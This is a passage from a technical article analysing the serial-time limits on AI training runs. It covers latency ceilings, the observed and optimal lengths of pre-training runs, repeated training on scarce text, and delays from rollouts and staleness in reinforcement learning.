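| D^0.69 | 10³⁷ |

The researchers' most optimistic case uses a batch-size law from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and reaches 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP. A run of that size would use more energy than the world consumes in a year, so latency would not be the limiting factor. Under the same law, utilization would stay good up to 3 × 10³³ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸. Using the exponent of 0.47 that Zhang, Morwani and colleagues measured, Epoch AI estimates that good utilization would end at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

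These ceilings differ by more than seven orders of magnitude, even though the exponents behind them all come from serious attempts to measure or bound the same thing. The table extrapolates those fits to models many thousands of times larger than the ones measured. The most worrying case is the first row, where the usable batch stops growing at 4 million tokens while models keep getting deeper. The ceiling would then be about forty times lower than in the simple calculation. But this case is unlikely, because Trinity Large and the Nvidia experiments with Muon already used batches of 75 million tokens or more.

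Depth is less well understood. If a developer could keep the number of blocks at 100 while the batch grew as the cube root of the data, the formula would give a ceiling of about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues did not test whether their way of adding layers was the best, and Epoch AI found little other research on how much performance a wide, shallow model loses. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* mentions experiments in which researchers removed up to half of the middle layers of a trained model with little harm, but this doesn't show that the model could have learned as well without them.

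### How far current runs are from the limits

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is 1/40 of the amount at which H100s start to lose efficiency and about 1/46,000 of the simple latency wall. Such estimates are rough when a developer keeps its methods secret. For example, Epoch AI inferred the figure for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from its benchmark scores. The closed frontier models of 2026 have no published compute figures to compare with the wall.

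Nesov guesses that the largest models of 2026 took about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train and have 1.3 trillion active parameters. These figures imply about 170 trillion training tokens. With 100 blocks and a batch of 4 million tokens, the minimum duration would be 42 hours, and with a batch of 60 million tokens it would be less than three hours.

Steps in real runs are also far longer than the minimum. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates 6.2 seconds per step for Meta's training of Llama, about 1,700 times the 3.6 milliseconds in the calculation. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a single matrix multiplication on one chip typically takes 1 to 10 milliseconds when training a large model, so a latency of 9 microseconds adds less than 1 per cent.

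Newer hardware affects the utilization limit more clearly than it affects the wall. By Nesov's figures, Nvidia's Rubin chips perform 3.5 times as many operations per second as the GB200 generation but have only 2.75 times the memory bandwidth, so keeping them fully used takes larger matrices. But both generations connect a whole rack of chips with fast links instead of a group of eight, which brings them closer to the third row of the hardware table. The wall moves only if latency falls, and in 2024 Epoch AI reported that latency had improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance.

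### What the calculation leaves out

Most of the model's simplifications make the minimum duration too short. For example, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat the attention layers, which let each token draw on earlier ones, as if they ran alongside the rest of the block. Some models work this way, but in a standard one the attention layers come first, so a token goes through four multiplications per block in each direction instead of two. Counting all four doubles the minimum duration and cuts the ceiling to a quarter.

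*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* counts all eight multiplications and puts each at 13.7 microseconds. It also assumes a nine-month run and a batch of 60 million tokens, rumoured to be GPT-4's. These assumptions allow a model with 700 trillion parameters to be trained with 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, which implies about 850 layers and a tenth of a second per step. A three-month run under the same assumptions would allow about 10³¹ FLOP, half of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figure. The larger batch makes up for most of the added depth and latency.

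Assuming a fixed latency is also optimistic, because the 13.7 microseconds apply only within a group of eight chips. With standard software and a tree-shaped network, latency rises by about 10 microseconds each time the number of groups sharing a multiplication doubles. For a cluster of 300 million H100s, Epoch AI calculates 50 microseconds per multiplication, which lowers the nine-month ceiling to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Connecting every machine directly to every other would avoid most of this increase but require a far more complicated network.

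The minimum of 4 × L × t_L leaves out the time the copies of the model need to combine their gradients at the end of each step. *MLSYS·IM* (Reddi, 2026), a framework for estimating the performance of machine-learning systems, uses a formula in which n participants pass 2(n − 1) messages in sequence. With a thousand copies and a microsecond per message, that adds 2 milliseconds to a 3.6-millisecond step. DiLoCo would avoid most of this delay, but it wouldn't shorten each worker's own steps. The optimizer adds about 0.2 milliseconds more if it is Khona and colleagues' version of Muon, which does 48 dependent multiplications at 4.5 microseconds each.

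Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also assume that chips never fail. If each machine in a cluster of 100,000 fails once every five years, the cluster has a failure every 26 minutes. They expect such failures to be troublesome but manageable, and a developer can limit the loss by saving the model often. Even if all these omissions made the minimum ten times longer, a run of Grok 4's size could finish in little more than four days, so latency is not why the largest runs last for months.

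## Why do developers end training runs after months?

Technical reports from 2024 to 2026 mostly give between three weeks and three months for a large run. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a small run of about 23 days. At the long end, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-month job for an unnamed model. It also cites the 54 days that Meta needed for its largest Llama 3 model. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) covers a 560-billion-parameter model, and *Olmo 3* (2025) covers a 32-billion-parameter model. *Apertus* (2025), on a Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, gives only an estimate of how long training would take on a cluster that already works well.

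| Run | Published | Chips | Duration of pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters (Meta) | 2024 | 16,384 | 54 days |
| Unnamed model (Wan and colleagues) | 2025 | 9,600 | three months |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 2025 | 4,096 | about 90 days (estimate) |
| LongCat-Flash | 2025 | tens of thousands | under 30 days |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 2025 | 512, then 1,024 | about 47 days |
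| Trinity Large | 2026 | 2,048 | 33 days |
| EngGPT2 | 2026 | up to 512 | about 23 days |

These durations vary much less than the amount of computation. EngGPT2 took 5.5 × 10²² FLOP. Olmo 3 took about 19 times as much (by the 6ND rule) in twice the time, and Apertus took over 120 times as much in about four times the time. Developers with more computing to do mostly use more chips.

The very largest runs may last longer. Emberson and Edelman (2025), in *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, a short analysis for Epoch AI, studied language models that were among the five largest by training compute when they came out. Across the 38 such models released since 2020 for which they had estimates, training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year (90 per cent interval 1.3 to 1.5), doubling roughly every two years. They estimate that longer training has supplied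 about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

Their trend line reaches 8.6 months in May 2027, which implies about seven months for a frontier model released in October 2026. Every run in the table is far shorter. That does not refute the trend, because few of these runs were among the five largest of their time, and the companies that train the largest models seldom publish such details. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told Filan in a 2024 podcast interview, *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, that his staff fill the gaps with benchmark scores, leaks, and guesses about which chips a company used and for how long. For Google's Gemini Ultra, they combined benchmark scores with guesses about the chips and training time to estimate 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which Sevilla said could be wrong by a factor of five. The narrow interval around 1.4 reflects the scatter among the 38 models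 and does not account for any consistent error in such guesses.

### The case for starting later

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, argue that a very long run is a mistake even if nothing goes wrong with it. Suppose that a developer must finish by date T, starts on date S and buys its chips on the day it starts. H(S) is the price-performance of chips on that day, meaning the number of operations per second that a dollar buys. By the deadline, each dollar has paid for

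F = H(S) × (T − S)

operations. A later start raises the first factor and lowers the second. If price-performance grows exponentially at rate g, then

dF/dS = H(S) × [g(T − S) − 1]

and F is highest when T − S = 1/g. At that length, the proportional gain from another day's progress equals the proportional loss of training time. The condition has the same form as Charnov's rule for age at maturity.

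Price-performance doubled every 2.46 years in the data that Sevilla and his co-authors used, so g was ln 2 / 2.46, or 0.28 a year, and the best length was 3.6 years. Developers also have reason to wait because they find ways to reach the same performance with less compute, and because their budgets grow. The researchers used a rate of 0.54 for the gains in efficiency, based on a 2020 estimate of a 44-fold improvement over seven years. They used 1.03 for budgets, which means 2.8 times as much money each year. The effects multiply, so the three growth rates are added together.

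| What improves while the developer waits | Best length of run |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and budgets, with new chips added during the run | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| All three, with new chips added during the run | 10.2 months |
| Hardware and budgets | 9.1 months |
| All three | 6.5 months |

An early version of the article gave 2.5 months for the last case because of an arithmetic error. Sevilla and colleagues corrected their table in June 2023, but their conclusion still has the old figure.

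The earlier estimate of algorithmic progress came from computer vision and predated most work on large language models, so Emberson and Edelman updated the case that includes both hardware and algorithms. They estimated that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and hardware by a factor of 1.35. The corresponding rates are ln 3 = 1.10 and ln 1.35 = 0.30, which add up to 1.40. The limit is therefore 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months, as they report. Their 90 per cent interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because the factor for algorithms could be anywhere from 2 to 6 a year. The date at which frontier runs reach the limit is also uncertain, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

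The same formula shows how much a developer loses by choosing another length. At the 2025 rates, a run of length L yields a fraction gL × e^(1 − gL) of the maximum *effective compute*, which is the number of operations multiplied by how well the algorithms available at the start of the run use them. This comparison assumes that developers have the same budget and deadline.

| Length of run | Effective compute, compared with the best length |
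|---|---|
| 1 month | 28% |
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 24 months | 46% |

A developer loses very little by training for six months instead of nearly nine, and even a three-month run achieves two thirds of the maximum. The model therefore rules out runs of several years much better than it explains why a developer stops after two months instead of six.

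### Objections to the model

Few developers work to a fixed deadline, and many would wait longer for a better model. Sevilla and his co-authors reply that the argument doesn't depend on a deadline. Developers start runs at different times, and among the models released in any given quarter, the one whose run was closest to the best length will have used the most compute. Developers that train for much longer fall behind, even if they never considered how long to train. This reply assumes that competitors have similar budgets. A company with ten times its rivals' money could train for two years, lose more than half of its effective compute, and still release the strongest model.

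A developer can also rent chips, which Sevilla and his co-authors accept their model does not cover. A developer who could rent any number of chips would do best to wait until shortly before the deadline and then train very briefly on a huge cluster. But this is only possible for fairly small runs. Epoch AI estimates that a developer can rent up to about $30 million of computing power with almost no delay, enough for a run on the order of 10²⁴ FLOP. Grok 4 used about 500 times as much. Buying tens of thousands of GPUs takes around half a year, and building a data center for hundreds of thousands usually takes one to two years, although xAI built its Colossus cluster in 122 days.

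Chips also keep their value after a run ends, because the developer can use them to serve customers or for its next run. Buying the newest hardware shortly before the deadline therefore wastes less money than the model implies, which favours shorter runs. A developer that already owns its cluster faces a different decision, because every extra month spent on one run delays the next.

If new chips arrive during a run, the developer can add them. Emberson and Edelman say they left budgets out of the 2025 update for this reason, since a developer that can spend new money at any time doesn't need to wait for it. In the 2022 model, this reasoning holds if only hardware improves, and the best length goes back to 3.6 years. It fails when algorithms improve too. Sevilla and his co-authors showed this in May 2026 by adding a case where the developer commits to a training recipe at the start, and the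 recipe determines how well every later chip is used. The more hardware is on its way, the more the developer gains by waiting for a better recipe. With the 2022 growth rates, this shortens the best run from 14.6 months to 10.2.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If a developer's own purchases grow at that pace, and hardware and algorithms improve at the rates Emberson and Edelman estimate, the 2026 equation gives a best length of about 7.3 months instead of 8.6.

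Progress comes in jumps, although the model represents it as smooth. A new generation of chips appears every one to two years, so a developer that postpones a three-month run by a few weeks will usually train on the same chips as before. Sevilla and his co-authors expect this to change the best length by a few months at most, and the 2025 rates support that estimate. Hardware contributes only 0.30 of the total rate of 1.40, so if waiting never brought a better chip, the best length would rise from 8.6 to 10.9 months. Jumps in algorithms matter more, because a developer can't plan around a discovery nobody has made yet. Sevilla and his co-authors think this uncertainty favours shorter runs, by analogy with investors who avoid tying up money for long when they can't foresee returns.

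New chips may also work poorly at first. Arcee trained Trinity Large on a generation of Nvidia hardware so new that Sirovatka and colleagues expected frequent failures. They had to try successive development versions of PyTorch, the standard training software, to find one that supported the chips without slowing them down. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes similar trouble with Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model trained on the previous generation of chips. Throughput fell from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second when the developers went from 16 machines to 60, and loading the data at the start took over eight hours. These problems reduce the gain from waiting for the latest chips, at least for the first developers to use them.

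The most serious objection is that a later model can start from the weights of an earlier one. In the interview with Filan, Sevilla compared a ten-year training run to the first project to sequence human DNA, which a rival with better technology set out to overtake. But the older project sped up once it had competition, and the two projects announced their first drafts together in 2000. A developer could likewise improve its training methods partway through a run and keep what the model has learned.

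The model can be extended to cover this. Suppose that the developer buys its chips at the start but can apply every algorithmic improvement as soon as it appears. If hardware improves at rate h and algorithms at rate a, the best length becomes

ln(1 + a/h) / a

With the 2025 rates, this gives about 17 months, twice the 8.6 months for a fixed recipe. Real developers fall between the two. They can change the data, the learning rate or the software during a run, and Wan and his co-authors describe such changes as routine. Over three months, ByteDance's engineers stopped training jobs 9,582 times to adjust code or data, 17 per cent of all recorded interruptions. But a better architecture often requires a network with a different shape. If developers get better at carrying old weights into new designs, a single run could remain short while the model's total training goes on for years.

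### A test against past runs

In spring 2023 a participant in a mentorship programme with Epoch AI tested the 2022 model on real runs. Of the 746 runs in Epoch AI's data, 95 had enough information for most of the tests. The longest, in 2019, took 4,320 hours, or six months. The strictest version of the limit, updated for faster algorithmic progress, was 5.4 months. The 2019 run exceeded that version but was shorter than all the others.

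The evidence did not support the model's account of how developers decide. If developers trade training time against better hardware, they should use recent chips, and among runs in the same year, the longer ones should use less cost-effective chips. But the average run used a GPU that was 2.54 years old, which meant paying about twice as much for the same computation as with the best chip available. Run length and price-performance were unrelated in every year except 2016, which had only four runs. The results were much the same for runs of over 100 hours and for those of more than 10²⁰ FLOP. EngGPT2 also fits this pattern of using older hardware, as its developers trained it on A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

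Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, also said that they and others did not plan runs this way, because hardware and algorithms improve too unpredictably. They claimed that OpenAI changed hardware partway through training GPT-4, which made the run longer. This is hearsay, but if true, it is an example of the hardware swap that the original model ruled out.

The participant concluded with more than 95 per cent confidence that the model did not describe past decisions, but still found its limits plausible. These views are compatible because competition can penalise very long runs even if no developer calculates the best length. The data provide little support for any particular limit, though. If no run has lasted longer than six months, limits of nine months and three years fit the data equally well. Most of the 95 runs were also small by today's standards, and a company that spends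 hundreds of millions of dollars on a run has more reason to plan it carefully.

### Broken machines and failed recipes

Hardware failures often interrupt large runs. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, reports 466 interruptions in the 54 days of Llama 3's pre-training, or one every 2.8 hours. *MoFa* (2025) reports that 419 were unexpected. The number of failures grows roughly in proportion to the number of chips. BLOOM, an earlier open model, had one or two GPU failures a week on 384 GPUs, while Llama 3, which used 43 times as many GPUs, had about 54 unexpected interruptions a week.

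In the early 2020s, such failures could severely disrupt a run. According to Meta's logbook for OPT, a 2022 language model, engineers could not keep training going on 128 machines for more than a day or two at a time. One run in the 2024 survey lost 56 per cent of its time to failures.

Developers have since become much better at recovering from failures. Wan and his co-authors report that ByteDance's three-month job spent 97 per cent of its time on productive training, so interruptions took up less than three days. LongCat-Flash's developers report that their system was available 98.48 per cent of the time, or all but about eleven hours a month. Most failures at ByteDance produce an error message within about a minute, and engineers or software can find the faulty machine in another 2 to 15 minutes. Failures that give no clear signal take longer to trace. It took more than eight hours of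 testing to find a chip that occasionally produced wrong results without reporting an error.

Failures of this kind don't explain why runs end. If a developer loses a constant 3 per cent of its time to them, a run twice as long still does twice as much training. The loss multiplies F by 0.97 and leaves the best length at 1/g. Sevilla and his co-authors list broken hardware among the reasons for shorter runs, but that is a reason only if the chance of losing work increases with the length of the run.

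A bad recipe creates that risk, because the fault may show up late and affect everything since the start. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia's report on a model with 550 billion parameters, describes a run planned for 20 trillion tokens. Some time after the first 16 trillion, the training loss began to diverge, rising when it should have fallen. A likely cause was the four-bit numbers used for most of the training, which save time but are imprecise. The developers went back to the copy saved at 16 trillion tokens and continued with 16-bit numbers, but the loss diverged again. Saved copies let them test this without repeating four fifths of the run, but going back to a copy doesn't undo a mistake made before it was saved.

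Sevilla recalled an interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave this risk as a reason to scale up gradually. In Sevilla's paraphrase, a developer should test its methods on successively larger models rather than train one model for a very long time only to see the run go badly wrong. This is a reason to avoid a first run of a year or more, but a weaker one for a developer that has already trained several models with nearly the same recipe.

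### Release dates

Developers usually decide the length of a run before it starts. Nvidia planned a warmup-stable-decay schedule for Nemotron 3 Ultra, with the learning rate declining over the last 5 trillion tokens. The run was therefore due to end after a set number of tokens, even if the model could still improve. With such a schedule, however, the developer can extend the stable phase at any time before the decline begins.

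Developers can release a model while they still think more training is worthwhile, as they did with Olmo 3. Its final stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from the results, lasted about five days, at least one of which was lost to instability. After the release, the developers continued their best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and published the result as Olmo 3.1.

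By one account from within Epoch AI, developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late. The growth rates Sevilla gave in 2024 suggest how large that loss is. Training compute was growing about 4-fold a year, and the compute needed for a given performance was falling about 3-fold a year. Together, these raised the effective compute of new frontier models about 12-fold a year, or 1.9-fold in three months. A developer that extends a three-month run to six months doubles its training compute, but the effective compute of its competitors' new models nearly doubles in the same period. The developer gains about 7 per cent on them and goes three more months without a new product.

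Investors may add to the pressure to end runs. In its analysis of delays, Epoch AI argues that investors will pay for larger clusters in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and wait to see what each stage earns. Revenue usually comes only after a release, so a company that needs money for its next cluster has a reason to finish the current model. This argument is based on a prediction about investors, not on records of why particular runs ended.

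### Choice and constraint

A developer can't shorten its next run much at short notice, because it can use only the chips it has. With 131,000 GPUs, eight times as many as it used, and the same efficiency, Meta could have trained Llama 3 in about a week, but a cluster that size would probably have taken a year or more to build. In the short term, then, runs have to last months because chips are limited, even though the minimum set by latency is far shorter.

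Developers choose how much to train their models, and they could make their runs considerably longer. Interruptions take up 2 or 3 per cent of the time on the best-run clusters, and the 2025 estimate of the best length is about three times the longest duration in the table. The available evidence suggests that developers stop sooner mainly because of competition, although the companies with the largest models have not published how they decide. The best length also depends on the speed of algorithmic progress. It would rise from 8.6 to about 17 months if progress slowed from 3 to 1.5 times a year, and fall to less than six months if progress accelerated to 6 times a year.

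## When does serial time run out before hardware does?

Latency does not yet limit ordinary pre-training, in which a model passes over its text about once and a step could take milliseconds. Serial time becomes a problem sooner if a run needs far more steps or if each step takes much longer. Repeated training on scarce text can multiply the number of steps several hundredfold, and reinforcement learning on long tasks can add hours of waiting before every update.

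### Repeated training on scarce text

A developer that runs out of new text can train on the old text again. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, tested how far this can go when computing power is not a constraint. The experiments used models of 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and pools of text of 0.33, 1 and 3 billion tokens. For each batch size, Min tuned the learning rate, the number of passes over the pool and the weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero. Min judged the results by *validation loss*, the loss on text outside the pool.

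On the pool of 1 billion tokens, all three models did best with about 64 sequences per batch, or 262,000 tokens. Two formulas from single-pass training give batches 2.9 and 4.7 times larger for the same compute. The table shows the results for the largest model, with the number of steps calculated from the other columns.

| Sequences per batch | Best number of passes | Gradient steps | Validation loss |
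|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20 | 305,000 | 3.017 |
| 32 | 20 | 153,000 | 3.001 |
| 64 | 20 | 76,000 | 2.977 |
| 128 | 16 | 31,000 | 2.998 |
| 256 | 12 | 11,000 | 3.037 |
| 512 | 8 | 3,800 | 3.124 |

The best run takes 20 times as many steps as the run with the largest batch. Its advantage is too large to be chance, since results from three separately drawn pools differed by only a few thousandths.

In a single pass, every batch is new, so whatever lowers the training loss tends to help on other text. On repeated text, a model can also lower its training loss by memorising particular passages. Late in training, the model with 512 sequences per batch had a lower training loss than the one with 64, but a higher validation loss. Min's explanation is that the noise in small-batch gradients acts as regularisation, making the model less likely to fit the peculiarities of its training text. The gradient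 from a large batch is close to the average over all the training text, including the part specific to particular passages. The random errors in small-batch steps make it harder for the model to settle on a solution that depends on those passages.

If noise were the only factor, batches even smaller than 64 sequences would work better. But with 16 sequences, the extra steps reduced the training loss further and raised the validation loss, so the best size balances the benefit of noise against the harm of more steps on the same text. The evidence for this explanation is indirect. When Min added artificial noise to large batches, the gradients spiked repeatedly and training became unstable.

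Repeating text helps when new text is scarce. With 64 sequences per batch, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did about as well on the repeated pool as on a single pass over six to eight times as much text. Min then improved the recipe by cutting the documents into new sequences for every pass and changing how the model stores and regularises its vocabulary. The best loss fell to 2.946 after 32 passes, and the best batch size for the two smaller models rose to 128 sequences. The best batch size and number of passes were also higher with larger pools.

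### A run of 22.6 years

Min extended the results to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of unique text. The fitted trends give about 214 passes over the text with 1,536 sequences per batch, or 340 million gradient steps. At an estimated 2.1 seconds per step on 6,144 H100 GPUs, the run would last 22.6 years.

Schaipp's law gave about 660,000 steps for a single pass over the same amount of text. Repetition accounts for a factor of 214 of the difference, and the smaller batch for another factor of 2.4. The run takes about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the 6ND rule, less than twice the estimate for Grok 4, but the batch is too small to spread over enough chips to finish in a reasonable time.

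Min presents the figure as illustrative rather than conclusive, and nobody has tested the trends near this scale. The model is 47 times larger than the largest in the experiments, and the pool is more than 3,000 times larger. The formula for batch size is based on twelve observations and leaves nearly a quarter of their variation unexplained. The experiments covered only dense models trained with AdamW, and Min considers mixture-of-experts models especially likely to change the conclusions.

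The result also depends heavily on the amount of text. Combining Min's formulas for passes and batch size gives

number of steps ∝ D^1.15 / N^0.56

where D is the number of unique tokens and N the number of parameters. With 1.4 trillion unique tokens, or 20 per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model would need about 35 million steps, and at the same 2.1 seconds each the run would last 2.3 years. The ratio of text to parameters in the 22.6-year example is about 143, whereas the experiments went no higher than 20.

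The formula also implies that a model ten times larger needs 3.7 times fewer steps, because it learns what it can from the text in fewer passes. A developer could therefore use more hardware to reduce the number of serial steps, although each step would take longer and the finished model would cost more to run. Min kept model size fixed for that reason, and also excluded ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models that could be trained in parallel.

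A developer could also stop early, because the last passes before Min's target lower the loss only slightly. That target is the first pass at which the predicted loss is within 0.001 of its minimum. In the improved recipe with 64 sequences per batch, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's loss fell from 3.381 after one pass to 2.946 after 32, with 83 per cent of that improvement achieved after 8 passes and 95 per cent after 16. If the large run behaved the same way, a quarter of the 22.6 years would bring most of the improvement.

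Shorter steps would also reduce training time. In Min's simulation of H100 clusters, eight times as many GPUs made a step of the 70-billion-parameter model 3.75 times faster, which would cut the run from 22.6 years to six on about 49,000 GPUs. Dividing the model further did not help, but the simulation never split a sequence between chips or a weight matrix among more than eight chips. At the theoretical minimum of 3.6 milliseconds per step for a model with 100 blocks, 340 million steps would take two weeks. The 22.6-year forecast therefore assumes conventional training methods.

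### What to do under a deadline

With less time, the best batch size is larger, because a larger batch covers more text per step. But Min found that using all available GPUs can be a mistake even when time is short. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached its lowest loss with a large batch on 64 GPUs when there was time for 8,000 steps, but a smaller batch on 16 GPUs did better when there was time for 32,000.

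A larger batch can quickly go from slightly better to clearly worse. When each pass used freshly cut sequences, the loss after 3,815 steps was 3.137 with 512 sequences per batch and 3.128 with 1,024. With 50% more steps (5,722), the losses were 3.091 and 3.122, even though the larger batch had processed twice as much text. DiLoCo, a method of occasional synchronisation, did not reliably lower the validation loss of the larger batch but did improve its scores on question-answering tests.

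The model gets gradually worse as the deadline tightens. With the improved recipe, the best run with 512 sequences per batch reached a loss of 3.030 in about 13,400 steps, while the best run with 64 reached 2.946 in about 122,000. A developer that had time for only a ninth of the serial steps would end up with a loss 0.084 higher, but the model would still be usable.

### Why an update waits for its rollouts

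In reinforcement learning, the model makes complete attempts at tasks, called *rollouts*. A program or another model scores them, and an update makes the choices in the better ones more likely. During pre-training, the text already exists, so chips can process all the tokens of a passage together. During a rollout, the model has to generate the text one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. A rollout of 32,000 tokens therefore takes 32,000 sequential passes through the network, or about eleven minutes at 50 tokens per second. If the model writes and runs programs as part of the task, it also has to wait for their results.

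Adding chips barely shortens a rollout. As Fu, Gao and colleagues explain in *AReaL* (2025), spreading the same rollouts over more chips leaves each chip with fewer rollouts, but each chip must still fetch the model's weights from memory for every token. Beyond some point, this fetching takes most of the time, and more chips add no throughput.

Many developers use a method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), in which the model attempts each task several times. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, write the central quantity, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, as

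advantage = (score of the attempt − group mean) / group standard deviation

An update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The group mean isn't known until the last attempt has a score, so the update has to wait for the slowest rollout. On a typical coding task, *Heddle* (2026) found that the slowest rollout took more than four times as long as the median. *SortedRL* (2026) puts the rollouts for a single update of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at 15 to 20 minutes.

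The wait for rollouts can also grow during training. In the experiments in *Libra* (2026), the average rollout grew from about 2,500 to 11,500 tokens as the model changed how it answered. Generating rollouts eventually took longer than updating the model.

If every update uses only rollouts from the latest version of the model, the run lasts at least

number of updates × duration of the slowest rollout

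If each of 1,000 successive updates must wait for an eight-hour rollout, training takes at least 8,000 hours, or 333 days. Each wait is eight million times the 3.6-millisecond latency of a pre-training step. More chips could reduce the number of updates by producing more rollouts for each one, but only until the batch reached its critical size. That size may be large for such complex tasks, though nobody has measured it for rollouts that last hours.

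At present, runs on such tasks use few updates. In *QwenGyre*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8 to build whole software repositories. They raised its score on the NL2RepoBench test from 52.5 to 58.5 per cent with 48 updates. Even with an eight-hour wait for each update, that would take only 16 days. The limit becomes serious when a model needs hundreds or thousands of updates.

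OpenAI spent ten months training OpenAI Five, the reinforcement learning system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that the developers changed the system about every two weeks, some twenty times in all, using a technique they called surgery that let training resume with little loss of skill. The ten months don't show that serial time was the constraint, because the developers were improving the system throughout.

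### Training on rollouts from older versions

In *asynchronous* reinforcement learning, some chips keep generating rollouts while others update the model. By the time a rollout finishes, the model has been updated several times. The number of these updates is the rollout's *staleness*, and developers usually set a maximum, which *DORA* (2026) calls K.

Suppose that a rollout lasts R hours and starts with version i of the model. It has to finish in time for the update that turns version i + K into version i + K + 1. Up to K + 1 updates can therefore take place during one rollout, and the time per update is at least

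R / (K + 1)

The next table applies this to 1,000 updates with eight-hour rollouts, assuming that the model learns as much from outdated rollouts as from fresh ones and that the developer has enough chips to generate the overlapping rollouts.

| Largest staleness allowed | Shortest time per update | Shortest duration of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 hours | 333 days |
| 1 | 4 hours | 167 days |
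| 3 | 2 hours | 83 days |
| 7 | 1 hour | 42 days |
| 15 | 30 minutes | 21 days |

Fu and colleagues also interrupt rollouts whenever new weights are ready. The chips load the new weights and continue the unfinished text, so the later part of a long rollout comes from a more recent version of the model than the beginning. On mathematics and programming problems, their system trained up to 2.77 times as fast as synchronous systems with the same number of GPUs, and the final models were as good or better. Much of that gain comes from using chips that would otherwise sit idle until the slowest rollout finished.

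Loosening the limit on staleness can shorten training steps further. In *RLAX* (2025), a report on a system for Google's TPU chips, raising the maximum staleness allowed in training from 16 to 32 cut the average time per step from 75 to 45 seconds.

Wang and colleagues compared three ways to divide machines between rollouts and updates when rollouts last hours, keeping average staleness the same. One splits the machines permanently into two groups, another switches all of them back and forth, and their own method moves small groups to updating as rollouts finish, then returns them. For the 2.4-trillion-parameter model, the 48 updates took 134.6 hours with the permanent split, 91.5 hours with switching and 75.4 hours with the new method. The training scores were about the same. The permanent split, which is the asynchronous arrangement, was slowest because the machines reserved for updates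 spent so much time waiting for rollouts.

The 48 updates took 75.4 hours, an average of 1.6 hours each. At that rate, 1,000 updates would take 65 days. A single task often delayed its group for much longer than 1.6 hours. For 61 per cent of the tasks with complete records, the slowest attempt ran for at least four hours. The developers could still update every 1.6 hours on average because they made several updates from one set of rollouts and started some rollouts early.

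In their tests, a 122-billion-parameter model was updated three times between releases of new weights to the machines that generate rollouts. Twelve updates took 16.1 hours, or about four hours for every three updates. The slowest of a task's 16 attempts took just under three hours on average. Most of a batch has to finish before the third update, so more machines could hardly have cut the four hours to less than three without allowing more staleness.

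Developers can also cut rollouts short. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *KLong*, trained a model to reproduce the results of research papers, a task that can take more than 12 hours. They considered training on complete attempts infeasible, so they stopped each attempt after a set time, such as two hours, scored the unfinished work, and lengthened the limit in stages. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score from 55.9 to 62.6 per cent. This method keeps the wait short, but the model gets no feedback on what it would have done after the longest limit.

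### How much staleness a run can bear

An outdated rollout contains tokens the current model might no longer produce. Training methods correct for this by comparing how likely each token is under the old and new versions of the model, and they usually limit, or *clip*, the effect of tokens whose probability has changed a lot. The correction becomes less reliable the more the two versions differ.

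Song and colleagues measured where training breaks down, using GRPO without special corrections for staleness on Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. They sent new weights to the rollout generator every S updates. The largest learning rate at which training remained stable fell roughly as 1/S. Above that rate, the score improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate, but not below the limit, only delayed the collapse, so a long period of improvement did not prove that a run was stable.

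This result suggests that more staleness can keep chips busy without shortening the serial part of a run. Suppose a developer doubles the permitted staleness and can therefore make twice as many updates a day. If the developer must halve the learning rate to keep training stable, and this makes each update half as useful, the model learns no faster than before. A developer whose learning rate is well below the stability limit can still allow more staleness without slowing learning, which may be why Fu's and Wang's groups saw no harm. Better corrections might also raise the limit.

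Other experiments confirm the harm but suggest that developers can reduce it. When *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) increased the number of updates per set of rollouts from 4 to 16, average accuracy after the same 1,600 gradient steps was lower for all three training methods it tested. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025), mixture-of-experts models collapsed early if developers reused a batch for several updates without clipping, or without routing tokens to the same experts as during the rollout. The system in *RLAX* learned well with high staleness in its main run, but a 3-billion-parameter model trained on only ten samples learned more slowly.

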